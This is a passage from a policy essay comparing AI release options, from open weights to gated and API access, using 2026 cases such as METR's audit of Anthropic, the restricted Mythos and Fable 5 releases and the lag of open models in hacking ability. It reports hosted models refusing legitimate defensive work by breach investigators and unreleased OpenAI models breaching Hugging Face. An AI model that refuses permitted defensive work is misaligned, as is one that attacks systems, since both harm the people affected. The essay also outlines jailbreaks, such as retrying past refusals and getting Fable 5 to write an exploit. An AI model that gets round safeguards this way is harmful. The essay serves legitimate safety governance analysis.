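However, the purchase price overstates the difference, because laboratories can rent GPUs. They can also query Llama through a commercial host, which would cost about $105 for the same study. But a host that offers only queries doesn't let researchers examine the model's internals, which is the main scientific reason for wanting open weights.

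Having a copy of the model also makes research easier to repeat. A developer can change or withdraw an API model without notice, while a downloaded model stays the same. Governments can also interrupt access. Stanford HAI reports that a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Some small models run on a personal computer, so researchers with little money can download one and have a stable model with full access to its internals, though their findings may not hold for the largest models.

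### Who chooses the researchers?

Under gated access, the developer decides who studies the model and often what they may publish, as OpenAI did in its agreement with the GPT-2 partners. These decisions affect which questions researchers ask and which answers become public. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a developer who picks researchers by priority area may miss unforeseen contributions.

In 2021 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford proposed a neutral board for staged release, which would take some of these decisions away from the developer. Shevlane suggested a similar central hub that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which functions. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended that policymakers create an independently mediated programme for researchers.

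Shevlane also appealed to outside governance to answer the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies. He argued that publishing weights lets many people use a model but gives none of them a say in how others use it. A public body that set the terms of access could give them that say. The argument works only if such a body can overrule developers, who have little reason to grant that power voluntarily. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described outside access to leading systems as dependent on the developer's discretion.

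Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows how much a company can offer while keeping that discretion. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic could require redactions. Solaiman commented that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

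Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw from the audit.

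### What METR could see and what it could publish

In November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

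Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

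Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company trains its models would help competitors. But it also matches the company's commercial interest, and outsiders can't judge whether a particular redaction was necessary or repeat the full analysis. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimated was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Readers have to choose between these explanations without most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

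Even so, the access let METR make a finding that API users could not have made. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

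Giving the evidence to a public body could reduce the dependence on Anthropic's permission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Would wider release bring better scrutiny?

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the public should have access to the models that companies use internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would require a company to deploy the model publicly for at least 90 days before using it this way. Otherwise, he expects companies to keep their best models to themselves,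 because preparing a public release takes work that doesn't help their research. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* adds that outside safety researchers could use such models to do much of their work, so when companies withhold them, these researchers lose a research tool as well as something to study.

Patel anticipates the objection that some models are too dangerous to release. He replies that a company whose safeguards are too weak for public release should not trust the model to build its successor either, since making a model safe for the public is only part of making it safe for that work. But a public model has to resist misuse by even its most determined users, while a company can choose and supervise the staff who use an internal one. A model with no harmful aims of its own could therefore be safe enough for internal research and still be unsafe to release.

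Public deployment also wouldn't give outsiders the evidence that METR used. Most users could only query the model, and Patel would let companies make the public version refuse advanced machine-learning research, the ability his rule is about. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access instead. Patel's rule would make testing more independent, since Anthropic would not choose the testers or edit their results.

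Stanford HAI makes a different argument for openness. Its director, James Landay, says people who download a model's weights still can't see what it learned from or why it behaves as it does. For instance, they can't study how the training data shaped its cultural assumptions. He wants developers to also release the code, the tools, and either the training data or thorough documentation of it that others can audit.

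The best reply is that researchers can answer many of these questions without a full public copy of the data. Solaiman and colleagues note that training sets can contain illegal, private and copyrighted material, and mention controlled alternatives such as the ROOTS tool, which lets people search the text used to train BLOOM. Researchers can also study fully open models such as OLMo and Pythia. However, a search tool only shows that a text was in the training set. To find out how that text changed the model, researchers may have to train another version without it. Few universities could afford to do that for a model the size of Kimi K3, even with all the data.

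## How much misuse do the intermediate options prevent?

Restricting access can reduce misuse in three ways. It can delay misuse, which gives people time to prepare. It can make misuse harder or more expensive, so that fewer attackers try and fewer succeed. It can also let the developer notice attackers and revoke their access.

Hosted and API access allow all of this, since every request goes through the developer's servers. Gating makes misuse harder because an attacker has to pass the vetting or get hold of somebody else's account. Staged release of weights, as with GPT-2, offers protection only until the last version is public. Once a model is downloadable, little besides the cost of running it hinders misuse, and the developer cannot recall it because taking the file off a website doesn't delete the copies people already have.

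*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes hacking tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on two downloadable Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The models' built-in safeguards barely hindered the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

Open models can also be cheaper to misuse. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, which got about as far. These figures are based on advertised prices for hosted use, so an attacker who runs the model privately would pay a different amount. A developer who makes its own model harder to misuse may only lead attackers to switch to a cheaper one.

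### Leaks and resold access

Gated downloads have a poor record. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. This restriction was supposed to be permanent, but about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta had no way to get them back. The leak of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 mattered less because Stability AI published the weights itself that month.

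API access does not leak in this way, but customers can resell their accounts. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined hacking frameworks, which direct a model through an attack, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One framework, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission.

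Reselling accounts defeats the vetting but only weakens the monitoring, because the requests still reach the developer, who can recognise a suspicious pattern and close the account. The attacker then has to buy another, an expense that an attacker with an open model avoids. Commenting on Anthropic's misuse reports, the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, and that the most capable attackers may choose others to avoid being seen. A fall in detected misuse could therefore mean that attackers have given up or that they have switched to other models.

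The NCSC's finding is less informative about the most powerful models. According to Martin, the agency found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. Restricting the best models does little to prevent attacks like these, but it might prevent attacks that only the best models make possible. Several companies tried to do that in 2026.

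### Who got the strongest models in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The reason given in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

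Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so they could find and repair such flaws first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic's partners were mainly there to fix their own products, unlike OpenAI's partners in 2019, who had studied the risks of GPT-2.

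| 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Some US organisations |
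| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public again |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | The public |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic describes them as two configurations, one with extra safeguards for general use and one with the relevant safeguards lifted for trusted partners. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages by model size, and every version eventually became public. Anthropic instead restricted the abilities it considered dangerous to vetted users.

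The separation depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. If a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers it. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who narrowly evades them should reach only harmless material. The worrying case is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, but Anthropic expects someone eventually will, so it also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks it missed.

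Anthropic changed its position oddly fast. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards strong enough for general access. It released Fable 5 a week later, a much shorter gap than the "under three months" given in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic had spent the month before launch building up its safeguards team, so the work was well under way, but the statement and the release are still hard to reconcile unless the company settled for less than it had asked for.

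### The June suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day, which shows how much power a developer has to revoke hosted access.

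The suspension also shows that withdrawing access can be indiscriminate. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair software lost access along with everyone else, and only some of the US ones had it back after two weeks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but says that this order was not part of a transparent process based on technical facts.

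The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and all the models it tried could write the same exploit. If the tests were fair, they are a good argument that the jailbreak added little danger, because other models already offered what it unlocked. But most of what is publicly known about the dispute comes from Anthropic, whose product was withdrawn. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

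OpenAI, by contrast, restricted GPT-5.6 because the government asked for a limited preview, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The post also says that OpenAI told officials who the partners were. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and that an executive order earlier in June had directed agencies to set up voluntary early access of up to 30 days. OpenAI objected to such arrangements becoming the normal process, saying they keep the best tools from people who need them, including those defending against attacks.

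The preview lasted 13 days, judging by the public release date in Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). Few organisations could repair much software in that time. The preview was more useful for testing safeguards, including whether they interfered with legitimate work. OpenAI had already run automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. A short preview adds ordinary customers doing ordinary work, which such searches lack.

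### Did the head start help defenders?

The best evidence for Anthropic's approach is its report, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that roughly 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. An attacker with the same model could have found many of them too.

Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic itself says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck, and a count of discoveries doesn't show how many were fixed in time. If fixes are slow, a longer head start mostly adds to the list of unfixed flaws, which could be dangerous if it leaked.

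The restriction also left most defenders out. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200 organisations by June. The choice was reasonable if a few widely used programs account for most of the danger. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes a similar priority for companies critical to the internet and for open-source maintainers.

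But a private company was deciding who could defend themselves first, and its launch partners included several of the world's richest technology firms. Solaiman had warned about this concentration of power in 2023. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. In the meantime it widened access through its own programme, and since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels. The newest version was still limited to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though the price had fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens.

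Lipton's complaint about GPT-2, that withholding a model is good publicity, also applies here, since Anthropic could advertise an exceptional model that few people could check. But a company can benefit from the attention and still have a good reason to restrict a model. In this case, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023.

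Another criticism is that restriction comes too late. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that open-weight models are already extremely useful to attackers. It cites an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, was competitive with the best closed models of the time on structured security tasks. But in the same evaluation Kimi was weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws, the abilities Anthropic was restricting. The argument is stronger as a forecast that restriction will come too late, which depends on how fast open models catch up.

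### How much time can staging buy?

A developer can delay misuse of a new ability only until somebody else releases a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards. The lag between closed and open models therefore sets a rough limit on how long staged release can delay misuse.

Recent estimates of this lag are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. A November 2026 report from Hugging Face, which Solaiman co-wrote, puts the lag at two to five months. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

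OpenAI took nine months to release all of GPT-2, which is longer than any of the current estimates except the older one for hacking. But Gokaslan and Cohen published their full-size copy about six months after OpenAI's announcement, so even in 2019 the delay was effective for less than nine months. The time available may have shrunk less than the comparison suggests. There has been a bigger change in how much a model can do by the time others match it.

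An average lag is only a rough guide, first because the lag depends on the task. AISI gave models 70 short security problems and found GLM-5.2 about as good as closed models released four months earlier. It also tested them on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older on that test. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks and because a model with the hacking skills may still get stuck if it can't plan over a long period.

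The simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so attackers who fine-tune them could do better than the tests indicate.

A more basic problem is that an average describes past advances, while a developer needs to know about the next one. If the gap of four to seven months had held for Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against such predictions because its measurements did not cover the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, and thought they might release them without safeguards. The NCSC noticed a rise in attacks from September,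 which fits the earlier dates, but those attacks relied on old weaknesses, so they are poor evidence that open models had caught up.

The average is also misleading because one early release is enough to end the protection. If nine companies need eight months to match a model and a tenth publishes equivalent weights after two, the protection lasts two months.

### Testing before an open release

A developer who intends to publish a model's weights can still take intermediate steps first. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so the tests before it have to cover what other people might turn the model into, as well as how it behaves as released.

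Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, it used "capture the flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. The resulting versions were less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold for high risk in both fields. gpt-oss might have slightly raised the biological ability available from open models.

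This is a much better test than asking the finished model a few dangerous questions, because it assumes that attackers will remove the safeguards. But it measures only what one team could achieve with 2025 methods, and the weights will still be available when methods improve. The comparison with existing open models has the same weakness as OpenAI's argument for the last GPT-2 release, because small increases in risk from each release can add up.

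Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a tiered approach that would make such tests a general condition of release. A developer would open a model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment could justify, and would publish the weights only with credible evidence that the risks were manageable. They object to treating openness as a goal in itself and to basing release decisions on commercial pressure. They also point out that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

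Getting every developer to take part is difficult. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company may freely release a model that another considers too dangerous to publish, and that developers have no common standard for deciding what to release. If only one developer follows the tiers, it bears the disadvantages of waiting, and the world gains at most the few months that the lag allows. The proposal would achieve far more if the leading open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, adopted it together.

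### When the closed model is the attacker

The intermediate options are meant to limit misuse by outsiders who get access to a model, but a model can also cause harm before its release. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators asked hosted models for help, but the models refused, so they used an open-weight model instead.

People who favour open weights can reasonably say that closed access failed twice, because the closed models still did harm and the safeguards on other closed models hindered the victim. People who favour restriction can answer that nobody should publish the weights of a model able to breach Hugging Face, since every attacker would then have it. They can treat the refusals as a fault in the safeguards, which developers can correct by placing fewer restrictions on known defenders.

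The two sides are partly talking about different risks. The options on Solaiman's gradient govern what outsiders can do with a model. They don't protect against what the model does while its developer is still using it internally. The breach therefore shows that a "fully closed" model can still be unsafe, and that a developer needs security around its own use of a model before it considers releasing it. It doesn't show that API access fails to prevent misuse.

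The refusals are more relevant to the choice between release options. Fable 5's classifiers also block requests that could serve either attack or defence, and an investigator studying an intrusion makes many such requests. Programmes like Anthropic's let security teams apply for looser safeguards, but an organisation already under attack may not have time to apply. With an open-weight model, it can start investigating at once and keep sensitive evidence on its own machines. It could do this with a model that is already public, so this need is not by itself a reason to publish the weights of the most capable models.
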